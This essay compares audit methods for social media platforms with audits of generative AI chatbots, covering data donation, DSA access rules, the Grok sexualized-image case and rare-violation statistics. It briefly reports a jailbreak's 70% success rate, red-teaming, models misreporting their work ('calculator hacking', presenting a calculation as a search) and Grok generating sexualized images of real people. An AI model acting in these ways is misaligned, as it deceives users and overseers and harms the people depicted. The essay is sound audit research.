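# Auditing Social Media Platforms and Auditing Generative AI: Which Methods Carry Over and Which Do Not

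## How social media platforms are audited and what the methods assume

In an audit of an online service, someone other than the team that built it checks in a structured way whether it behaves as its company claims or as the law requires. Over about the past fifteen years, academics, journalists and regulators have developed methods for auditing social media platforms and search engines. A regulator might ask, for example, whether a platform's algorithms amplify medical misinformation or recommend unsuitable videos to children, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which write a new answer to every request, raise similar questions, including how often they give wrong medical advice and whether they follow the rules their developers publish. The comparison gained legal weight on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission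 designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a law written with platforms and search engines in mind. How much of the older practice works on a chatbot depends on what those methods assume about the system being audited.

### The main methods

The method comes from studies of racial discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study", a field experiment that tests how landlords treat applicants of different races. A later version sends employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one under the name Emily and one under the name Lakisha, and compares the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing the algorithms of companies such as Google, YouTube and Netflix in a similar way. They noted that the purpose changes, because a housing study estimates how common discrimination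 is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an audit of Google Search examines Google specifically. That makes it more like investigative reporting, and makes organized resistance from the target more likely.

Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs. A researcher can read the platform's code; survey users or record what they normally see; send automated requests and save the responses (a scraping audit); run programs that pose as users (sock puppets); or pay real people to carry out set tasks. In practice, the evidence now comes from public posts, test accounts, records that users donate, and data that the company hands over.

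Collecting public posts is the simplest method. The researcher picks keywords or accounts and runs a script that requests every matching post and stores its text, date, and view and share counts. The researcher then sorts the posts, or a random sample of them, into categories such as accurate and false. The script may fetch web pages as a browser would, or it may use an API, an interface that lets software query the service. A journalist at *The Atlantic* fetched web pages from Netflix, repeatedly requesting its category addresses, and found 76,897 micro-genres of film.

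Platforms can restrict researchers' access to public posts. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023 and began charging between $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for a million. A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers can scrape posts without a platform's permission, but doing so carries legal risk. *Better Access* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) reports that platforms have suspended researchers' accounts and sued nonprofits, though by 2025 no such suit had succeeded on the merits. Even a complete collection of posts would not explain why the algorithm showed a particular post to a particular person.

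Test accounts give researchers a more direct view of the algorithm's effects. The researcher creates several accounts that differ in age, location or pattern of clicks, uses software to operate them simultaneously and in otherwise the same way, and records what each one receives. Because the researcher chose how the accounts differ, they can attribute differences in what the accounts receive to those choices. Accounts can also take on traits that people are reluctant to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. One drawback is legal risk. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues considered American computer-crime law so threatening that they preferred to hire human testers through a crowdsourcing site, though they thought it absurd that the law forbade programs from imitating people but not the reverse. Another drawback is that a test account has only the few weeks of history that its operator invented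 for it.

To learn what real people see, researchers have to ask them for data. In a data donation, users volunteer copies of their own records, which privacy laws in the EU and California help them get from the company, or they install a browser extension that saves pages as they appear. Chatbot users can also donate their conversations. Such records are far better evidence than memory. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% in surveys that compared what people reported doing with what they did. But donors choose whether to take part, and those with the most sensitive medical or financial records have the most reason not to. Researchers also don't assign donors to groups at random, so if poorer users receive worse search results, there may be several explanations.

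Platform companies hold the fullest records. Some have published archives or formed partnerships with academics, on terms that one observer of Meta's election research called "independence by permission". The best-known failure is Social Science One, through which Facebook gave researchers a large dataset. Years into the work, an independent researcher found that the data was fundamentally flawed. Mimizuka and colleagues report that half of it was missing because of production errors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the discovery invalidated years of research. It also argues that researchers need to keep collecting data independently, partly to check what platforms supply.

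A company could also hand over its code, but Sandvig and colleagues were skeptical of this approach, and their reason still holds. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, yet expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did, and investigators resorted to feeding it data and observing the output. A harmful pattern may arise only when the code runs on a particular set of data, and reading the code alone will not reveal such a pattern.

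### An audit of search results, worked through

Identical searches can return different pages even without personalization, which makes it hard to compare two accounts. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) shows how to deal with this problem. The study first appeared in 2013 and covered Google; the extended version adds Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that claims not to personalize. The experiments date from late 2012 and early 2013, so the numbers apply to Google as it was then, but the design is still a good model for similar studies.

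The team first listed what else could make two result pages differ. The search engine constantly updates its index, keeps slightly different copies of it in different data centers, infers users' locations from their network addresses, and runs experiments on its users. On Google, one search could also affect the results of the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, got links to the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. To measure this carry-over, the researchers ran pairs of searches with different gaps between them and compared the second search's results with those of the same search made on its own. When the gap was less than ten minutes, the two pages shared on average only seven results out of ten. The effect disappeared beyond ten minutes, so the researchers waited eleven minutes between searches.

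The other precautions follow from the same list. All accounts searched for the same words at the same moment, through the same data center and from neighboring network addresses. The team used the ordinary web page because earlier work had found that search APIs sometimes return different results. Some noise was unavoidable, so the team measured it by adding a control account identical to one of the others, since any difference between those two accounts' results had to be noise.

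For the main measurement they recruited 200 Google users in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $2 each. A web page ran the same 80 searches in each person's browser while that person was logged in. Every time a search went out, the researchers' server sent the identical search from two fresh accounts with almost no history. That gave three result pages per search, and two comparisons. If D is the share of results that differ between two pages, then

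personalization = D(user, control) − D(control, control)

The subtraction removes differences that would have appeared without personalization. The remaining differences averaged 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, where the test had 100 users. In a chi-squared test, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below 0.0001 at every position on the page. Results varied most between people for companies and political topics ("gap", "home depot", "human rights") and least for factual health questions such as "what is gout". The researchers read through the most personalized Google results and found that most of the variation reflected where the user lived.

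This established that Google personalized results, and roughly how much, but not what triggered the personalization. So the team built accounts that differed in one feature at a time. For gender they created four: one male, one "other" and two female, one of which was the control. Each account ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. The team compared pages using the Jaccard index, which is the number of results that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for no overlap. They used a second measure, Kendall's tau, to capture changes of order. Location affected the results, with the Jaccard index on Google averaging 0.91 between American states. Being logged in changed the order of results. Age, gender and browser made no difference that stood out from the noise. The team was surprised to find that a month of searching, clicking and browsing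 like a particular demographic group didn't either.

That last finding is open to question. The researchers acknowledge that longer experiments might have shown more, and they write that "we cannot claim the absence of personalization" because they tested only a finite list of searches and traits. Accidents can also make results look personalized when they are not. Nine of 22 machines that the team rented in one Amazon data center received results full of British links, apparently because Google treated the machines as being in the United Kingdom. Without a comparison group, that would have looked like a strong effect of something else.

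### What the Digital Services Act requires

For most of this history outsiders depended on what companies tolerated. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, replaces some of that tolerance with duties. The heaviest fall on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has formally designated. They apply from four months after the company receives notice. In the text that the Council of the European Union published, these are the provisions that matter for auditing:

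- Article 34, risk assessment. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The article names illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, and effects on gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being.
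- Article 35, mitigation. The company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include testing and changing its algorithms.
- Article 37, independent audit. At least once a year, at the company's expense, an outside organization checks whether the company has met its obligations under the act and its commitments under any codes of conduct. The auditor gets access to all relevant data and premises and issues an opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Union's detailed rules ask for a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no misstatement.
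- Article 40(4), non-public data. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company is established, can require it to open internal data to vetted researchers, whom the regulator approves one project at a time. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, gives personalized recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of such data.
- Article 40(12), public data. The company must let a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, have data that is publicly accessible in its interface, in real time where that is technically possible. On the reading in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), this covers scraping what the interface displays.

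To be vetted, applicants must belong to a research organization, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), the coordinator has 80 working days to turn an application into a formal request or explain why it will not. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Both kinds of access are for research on systemic risks in the EU, so a researcher who wants to know whether a service keeps its promises must connect that question to one of those risks. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that significant legal, technical and organizational barriers remain.

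### How a chatbot produces an answer

A search engine finds and ranks pages, whereas a chatbot writes text using a language model. The model is a program that computes with billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

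Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05. About one run in twenty will then name the wrong city, even with the same weights and question. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. That product is tiny for a long answer, so asking twice usually produces two different texts.

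The prompt is the text the model starts from. It includes the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, and sometimes notes from past conversations or pages from a web search. The company usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message that users generally do not see. The model's response is its output. Changing the system prompt can change the model's behavior without changing any of its weights.

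Several developers publish a specification, a document describing how their model should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A specification is an attractive standard for an audit because it describes what the company's own product should write, whereas a platform's rules mostly cover what users may post. Developers train the model to follow the specification, but training doesn't guarantee that any particular output will comply, so auditors have to measure compliance.

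### The case for borrowing from platforms

In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nobody outside the AI companies knew how many people used chatbots for self-diagnosis, how often the answers were wrong, or how often users got around the filters. Social media companies had come under pressure to publish transparency reports, which are regular public counts of harmful content and of what the companies did about it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI companies should do the same. The companies would define each kind of harmful output, explain how they detect it, report how often users encountered it, and assess their countermeasures. This need not be expensive, since they can estimate frequencies from a small sample of conversations. For example, software can pick out conversations that touch on medicine, and an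 expert can then judge whether the advice was wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that harm depends on how people use a system as much as on the system itself, and laboratory tests do not reveal use. They also concede the main difference between social media and generative AI, which is that researchers can see part of what happens on social media because much of it is public, but were "completely in the dark" about generative AI. They rightly take this as a reason for urgency, but it also means that outsiders would have much less to check a chatbot company's report against.

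*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces platform transparency reports to 2010, when Google disclosed that it had received more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports, but new voluntary reporting has fallen steeply since. Companies chose what to count and how, so readers could not compare reports, and third parties rarely had enough access to validate the figures. Reports under the DSA proved more informative. X's, for example, showed over 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Polish, Dutch and several other languages.

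Bommasani and colleagues draw on the platforms' record to propose six principles for reports on AI models. Three keep what platforms did well, which was to put information in one place, structure it clearly, and give enough context to interpret it. The other three correct what platforms did badly by having someone other than the company decide what goes in, standardizing the form, and making companies explain how they calculated each number. The proposal is sensible and would make reports comparable, but comparable numbers can still be wrong. The Facebook dataset shows how long an error can last when few people can check the data.

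*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) makes the broadest case for comparing chatbots with social media platforms. Both record what users do, personalize and moderate content, and hide how they reach decisions. But a chatbot is itself the conversation partner, usually gives one output at a time, and moderates before the user sees anything, often without a visible sign. Someone may notice when a platform deletes a post, but a chatbot can avoid a subject and still appear to have answered. Appel concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly differences of degree.

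That may be right about regulation, where the lessons concern oversight boards, researcher access and the protection of young people, but it is less convincing about measurement. Appel observes in passing that auditing probabilistic systems brings complexities that auditing traditional, deterministic social media algorithms does not. The contrast is a little too sharp, since Hannák's team needed twin accounts to measure how noisy a search engine was. Even so, what an auditor can conclude depends on how the evidence is produced, and that can differ even when the policy problems are similar.

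### What the platform methods take for granted

Behind all the platform methods lie four assumptions, which hold well for public posts and less well for personalized feeds and search.

1. A record exists. Somebody posted the video or wrote the page, and it is still there after people have looked at it. Personalization already weakens this, because the posts last while their arrangement on a user's screen does not. Sandvig and colleagues noted that a site which draws on personal data may never generate the same page twice, and Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, describe algorithmically curated content as dynamic and ephemeral. Unless the user or a researcher saved the page, only the company can know what was on it.

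2. Someone can sample the record. To say what share of the posts on a subject are false, a researcher needs a known set of posts to draw from. Platform tools have often supplied a lopsided one: CrowdTangle covered only larger public pages and groups, those with more than 25,000 followers. For search results no outsider has a list of all the pages that users received. The 11.7% that Hannák and colleagues found is therefore an average over 80 chosen searches by 200 paid volunteers, whose ages skewed young, and it could be higher or lower for Google's users as a whole.

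3. Other people can look at the same item again. A post has an address. A second researcher can open it and dispute the first one's judgment that it is false, and so can the company. Search results drift too fast for that. From one day to the next, Google's results for the same query had a Jaccard index of about 0.9, but the correlation between their orderings was only about 0.5. A later team can repeat the procedure, and it can inspect the original pages only if the first team kept copies.

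4. The investigator's wording does not create the thing observed. Searching a platform for posts about vaccines does not write any. Here, too, search and feeds are less tidy than an archive of posts. The choice of queries affects how much personalization an audit finds: in the experiments with test accounts, 88% of Google's results were identical for "what is" questions and 66% for searches about gadgets. An earlier search can leak into a later one, as "hawaii" did. A test account that clicks on videos also teaches the recommendation algorithm what to show it next, so the feed it records is partly its own doing. What the investigator changes in these cases is which items appear and in what order. Other people made the items, and would have made them without the audit.

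## Private conversations and the missing public record

When someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to fast with a stomach ulcer, usually nobody else reads the answer. If the answer is dangerous, no other user can report it and no researcher can find it with a keyword search. Platform audits depend on a record that outsiders can sample, but a chatbot conversation is recorded only in the user's account and on the company's servers.

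To estimate prevalence, the share of real conversations in which a behavior occurs, an auditor needs to know how many conversations show the behavior and how many there were in total. Because the conversations are private, the auditor has neither number. A newspaper that obtains one alarming transcript can't tell its readers whether such conversations make up one in a hundred or one in ten million.

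Some harms become public even though the conversations are private. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three kinds of harmful output: content that a user requests in order to harm others, such as a faked nude; wrong information that a user relies on; and offensive or defamatory material that nobody asked for. A faked nude is often shared outside the chat, where its victim may see it. But a user who gets the wrong divorce law may never find out, and a professor whom a chatbot falsely accuses of harassment is not in the conversation to see the accusation. The cases that reach the press are therefore a poor guide to which harms are most common.

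### Harms that could occur and harms that do

In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) distinguishes risks that could occur from those that are occurring. AI companies let outsiders "red-team" their products, or try to provoke harmful outputs. A successful attempt shows that the model can produce such an output, but not that anyone asks for it in ordinary use. The US standards institute NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and red-teaming provides little evidence of likelihood.

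Nicholas gives the example of the AI Democracy Project, whose testers found that leading chatbots often gave false election information, including wrong polling places. Shortly afterward, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from answering election questions worldwide. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this helped voters, because they had no way to find out how many people had been asking Gemini about elections or how often it had misled them. Intuition is an unreliable substitute for this information. Early research found that American high school students were cheating no more than they had before ChatGPT, though parents and teachers had expected a surge.

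There may also be harms that nobody has thought to test for. Few people would have predicted that children would eat laundry detergent pods because of TikTok, but the videos were public, so journalists and health officials could respond. Nicholas points out that if a chatbot recommended something equally bizarre, the public would have much more trouble finding out.

Auditors can answer some questions without evidence of real use. If a specification says that a model must never do something, one authentic violation shows that the model does not always comply, even if no ordinary user has encountered the problem. But auditors need evidence of real use to determine how much harm a model does or whether a fix has helped its users.

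### Grok's images on X

In one case a chatbot's outputs did leave a public record. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that publicly answers users who mention it in a reply. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. Outsiders could study the results with the ordinary methods for auditing social media platforms.

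For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images it generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. A Google model classified each image by the apparent age and gender of anyone shown and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the main proportions. Bouchaud also examined by hand the 2% of images that seemed to show someone aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire.

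The surrounding posts were also public, so Bouchaud could read the request behind an image and see whose photograph it altered. About 95% of the mentions were replies, nearly always under someone else's post. A later policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), adds that users did not need to trick the system because simple requests were enough, which an image file alone would not have revealed.

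Two other groups estimated totals. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The journalists used one model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They also reported the findings of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. CCDH drew a random sample from a slightly longer period.

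| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |

CCDH's calculation, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, is simple. The group classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualized, and Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in the period, so

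estimated total = (12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

Extrapolating in the same way from the 101 sexualized images of children in the sample gives an estimated total of 23,338. If the sample was random, the margin of sampling error is less than one percentage point for the 65% figure, and the estimated number of sexualized images of children ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The choice of definition affects these estimates much more than sampling error does. CCDH counted anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual, while the *Times* counted only women and aimed to be conservative. Neither figure counts the real people whose photographs Grok altered without their consent. But a critic who prefers a narrower definition can apply it to a new sample. Outsiders could also check whether a remedy worked. X limited image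 generation to paying users around 8 January and announced further restrictions the following week. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, from researching such images. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

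Much less is known about what people did with Grok in private. Conger and colleagues report that X's restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. According to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*, Google had indexed content that users passed on with Grok's "share" button, apparently believing it was not public. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

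That evidence proves that the private service produced such material, but not how often, because nobody outside the company knows how many private conversations there were or how the visible ones differ from the rest. The rate on X can't be used as an estimate, because the private rate could be higher or lower. Someone who replies to a woman's photograph in public may want an audience, while someone alone with the app may ask for things they would never request in public. The two services also had different restrictions.

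### WhatsApp as a closer precedent

Much of social media is private too, so the contrast between public platforms and private chatbots is too simple. Personalized feeds are one example, but messaging apps are more like chatbots. Researchers have studied WhatsApp even though it encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them.

WhatsApp chats are private by default, but some researchers have joined groups whose administrators posted invitation links on the open web. For *WhatsApp, Doc?* (2018), researchers used a script to find and join such groups, then extracted 454,000 messages from their own phone, covering 178 groups over six months. *Characterizing Attention Cascades in WhatsApp Groups* (2019) used the same approach in Brazil and gathered 1.75 million messages from 120 groups. Researchers can't join an ordinary chatbot conversation this way, because it has one human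 participant and no invitation link.

Other researchers asked users to donate their chats. WhatsApp lets users export a chat as a text file, and *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) describes an app that collects these files while protecting privacy. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) presents another donation tool, piloted in India and Brazil. Garimella has since used donations to study ChatGPT. Consent is simpler with chatbots. A WhatsApp donor hands over messages written by friends and relatives, who may not have agreed, whereas a chatbot user is the only person in the conversation, though they may write about others.

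Fact-checkers also run tip lines, WhatsApp numbers where people can forward messages they find suspicious. These work because the same rumor reaches many people, and only one of them has to doubt it and forward it. A chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches one person, and if that person believes it, nobody reports it. A tip line for chatbots could collect answers that alarm people, but it would miss wrong answers that seem plausible. Neither kind of tip line provides a total number of messages or answers to compare the reports with.

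WhatsApp is therefore the better precedent for collecting private conversations, but it has always been a weak basis for estimating prevalence. Chatbot auditors have an advantage here because a chatbot company normally stores the conversations and could count them, as OpenAI has done for some behaviors, whereas WhatsApp can't read its users' messages.

### What outsiders can collect without the company's help

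The right to publicly accessible data in Article 40(12) of the DSA seems unlikely to cover private chats. Researchers who want real conversations have relied on users to share them.

The most complete source is the user's export, which ChatGPT offers as a download. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. Researchers guided them through requesting their histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and then donating them. Exports include old conversations, so a study that begins today can cover several years of past use.

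When a service has no convenient export, researchers can use browser extensions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used one for Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Participants could review their conversations and black out passages before sending them. Nicholas notes that extensions need constant repair as companies redesign their sites, and that collecting data from phone apps is much harder.

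Researchers can also gather chatbot conversations that users have published through public links, as in the *ShareChat* dataset (2025). The users did not know that researchers would study them, so they had no reason to change their behavior. But they chose which conversations to share, and probably favored those they considered appropriate or valuable. More than 70% of the conversations are with ChatGPT and fewer than 1% with Claude, which makes comparisons between services unreliable.

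WildChat's creators instead put their own web page in front of OpenAI's models and let people use them free if they agreed to donate their conversations. Nicholas cites the finding that a publicly available "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked 70% of the time when WildChat's users tried it, a result no laboratory test could have provided. WildChat holds roughly a million conversations, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that people had to seek out an unusual interface, which skews the collection toward technical users. People who know that strangers will read their conversations also have good reason not to mention a medical problem.

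### A study of donated health conversations

In the largest recent donation study of health advice, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Participants exported their complete chat histories between December 2025 and February 2026. Before each upload, a program on the participant's own computer removed names and email addresses. Participants donated 202,590 conversations dating back to December 2022. Of these, 15,555 conversations from 754 people concerned health.

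A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated each health answer on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe that harm could be and how adequate any safeguards were, then gave it an overall safety score from 1 to 7. Each conversation was given the score of its worst answer, and the researchers called a score of 3 or below high-risk. By that measure, 20.6% of health conversations in Nigeria were high-risk, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. Questions about symptoms or existing conditions were high-risk in 33–48% of cases, compared with 8–12% for general health information.

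The researchers then took into account users' histories, which invented test cases lack. For 5,657 conversations, they compiled the lasting health facts that the user had mentioned in earlier chats and had the model score the answers again with that profile. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. Scores for fitness advice changed most, since a workout or a fast that suits a healthy adult can hurt someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

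These are ratings of risk, and the study did not observe what happened to anyone. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but that check could not reveal dangerous answers that the rating model had missed. Scoring each conversation by its worst answer also gives long conversations more chances to count as high-risk. The profile contains what the user had told ChatGPT at some point, but ChatGPT may not have had that information in its prompt when it answered. The second set of scores is therefore better evidence of whether the advice suited the person than of whether ChatGPT ignored something it had been given.

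### Who donates, and what they leave out

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn against reading their percentages as national rates. Two-thirds of the donors were men, and the median donor in Pakistan was 24. All of them did paid tasks online and were willing to sell access to their history. Heavy users also count for more, because the unit of analysis is the conversation. The median donor contributed 60 conversations but the mean was 162, so a minority with very long histories supplied much of the data.

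Most people who could donate their chat histories don't. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used donated histories to measure how often paid research participants let ChatGPT answer for them. Of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, 767 (27%) completed the original study and donated their histories. When the researchers later asked those 767 for a second set of records, 425 agreed, and they had used ChatGPT about as often as those who did not agree. That is reassuring about the second request, but it doesn't show how the 2,117 who never donated a history differ from those who did.

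A few missing participants can change the result. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of the 712,930 research tasks in the final sample of 408 people, but 21 of those people accounted for 64% of the cases. Without them, the figure would have been 0.40%. People who break a study's rules have an obvious reason to withhold the evidence, and so may people who use a chatbot for something illegal or shameful.

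People's circumstances also affect what they discuss with chatbots. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among participants with more symptoms of depression, compared with 3.1% among the others. If depressed people are less willing to donate their chat histories, a study that relies on donations will underestimate how often people talk to chatbots about mental health.

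Donors can also leave out conversations by deleting them before they export their history. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked participants for their entire histories but acknowledges that they could have omitted some conversations. A history from one service also does not cover everything a person does with AI. Among the 408 people in the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% also used another chatbot more than once a month.

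The effect of such omissions is easy to calculate if one knows how selective they are. Let p be the true share of harmful conversations, a the chance that a harmful conversation ends up in the sample, and b the chance for any other conversation. Then

observed share = p·a ÷ (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose that 2% of conversations are harmful. If harmful conversations are half as likely as others to reach the researchers, they will make up about 1% of the sample. If they are a tenth as likely, they will make up about 0.2%. Recruiting more donors in the same way does not help, because the error depends on how likely harmful conversations are to reach the researchers compared with others, and researchers cannot work that out from the donated conversations.

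Samples of chat logs can also overrepresent harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Such logs show in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but they can't show how often this happens, because they were included on the basis of harm.

Researchers can correct part of the problem if they also survey people who decline to donate. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people who had used the service longer were more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely to. The researchers applied a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating from their survey answers and adjusts the later analysis for it. This correction depends on assumptions about why people decline, and it can't restore a passage that a donor has blacked out.

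## Outputs produced on demand and different each time

Platform auditors sample posts that already exist, whereas chatbot auditors create their sample by sending prompts. Their results therefore depend partly on which prompts they choose and how often they send each one.

### The choice of prompts

Let p(x) be the share of all prompts that consist of the text x, and let r(x) be the probability that the model's output violates a rule when x is the prompt. The overall violation rate is the sum over all prompts:

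R = Σ p(x) · r(x)

Users determine p and the model determines r. Anyone who can query the model can estimate r for a given prompt by sending that prompt repeatedly. But estimating p requires data from users' real conversations, which are private.

Suppose a model violates a rule in 0.1% of its answers to ordinary prompts and 5% of its answers to sensitive ones. If 99 prompts in 100 are ordinary, R is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%. An auditor who wants to see plenty of violations might make half the test prompts sensitive, and would then measure 2.55% for the same model, 17 times as much. Publishing the two rates separately is better because readers can then apply their own estimate of the mix. If sensitive prompts make up 3% of use, the overall rate is about 0.25%.

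The gap can be much wider. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares OpenAI's safety tests with what its models did in ChatGPT. One standard test consists of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on harassment in 21.0% of its answers to those prompts, but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 answers in real use, a rate about 330 times lower. Results on such a test can even move in the opposite direction from real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, violations involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers in real use.

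OpenAI's researchers tried to do better by taking p from recent use. They took a random sample of real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. In 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by at least half, this "deployment simulation" predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

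Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection of donated chats, which are now two to three years old. On average, the estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates. For behaviors that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate the rate of harassment in ordinary chat, but not how often an agent misreports its work. The estimates may also be worse for other companies' models, since the WildChat conversations were with OpenAI's.

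### What a clean test rules out

Auditors often want to show that a model does not do something. If the true violation rate is r, the probability that n independent answers all comply is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

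upper bound on r ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean answers, the violation rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would produce 1,000 violations a day. To bring the upper bound on the rate down to one in a million, the auditor needs three million answers, all graded and all clean. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to papers from 1934 and 1983.

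The bound applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. An auditor who sends one prompt 3,000 times learns only about that prompt. A test that finds no violations can therefore be misleading. GPT-5.4 had a violation rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet in real use there were 11.4 violations per 100,000 answers.

Clean results also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a small model that its developers trained further to write a security check safely. In 2,000 attempts, the model typically produced no failures either before or after this training. By the 3/n rule, either version could have a failure rate of up to 0.15%, so the test can't show whether the training helped.

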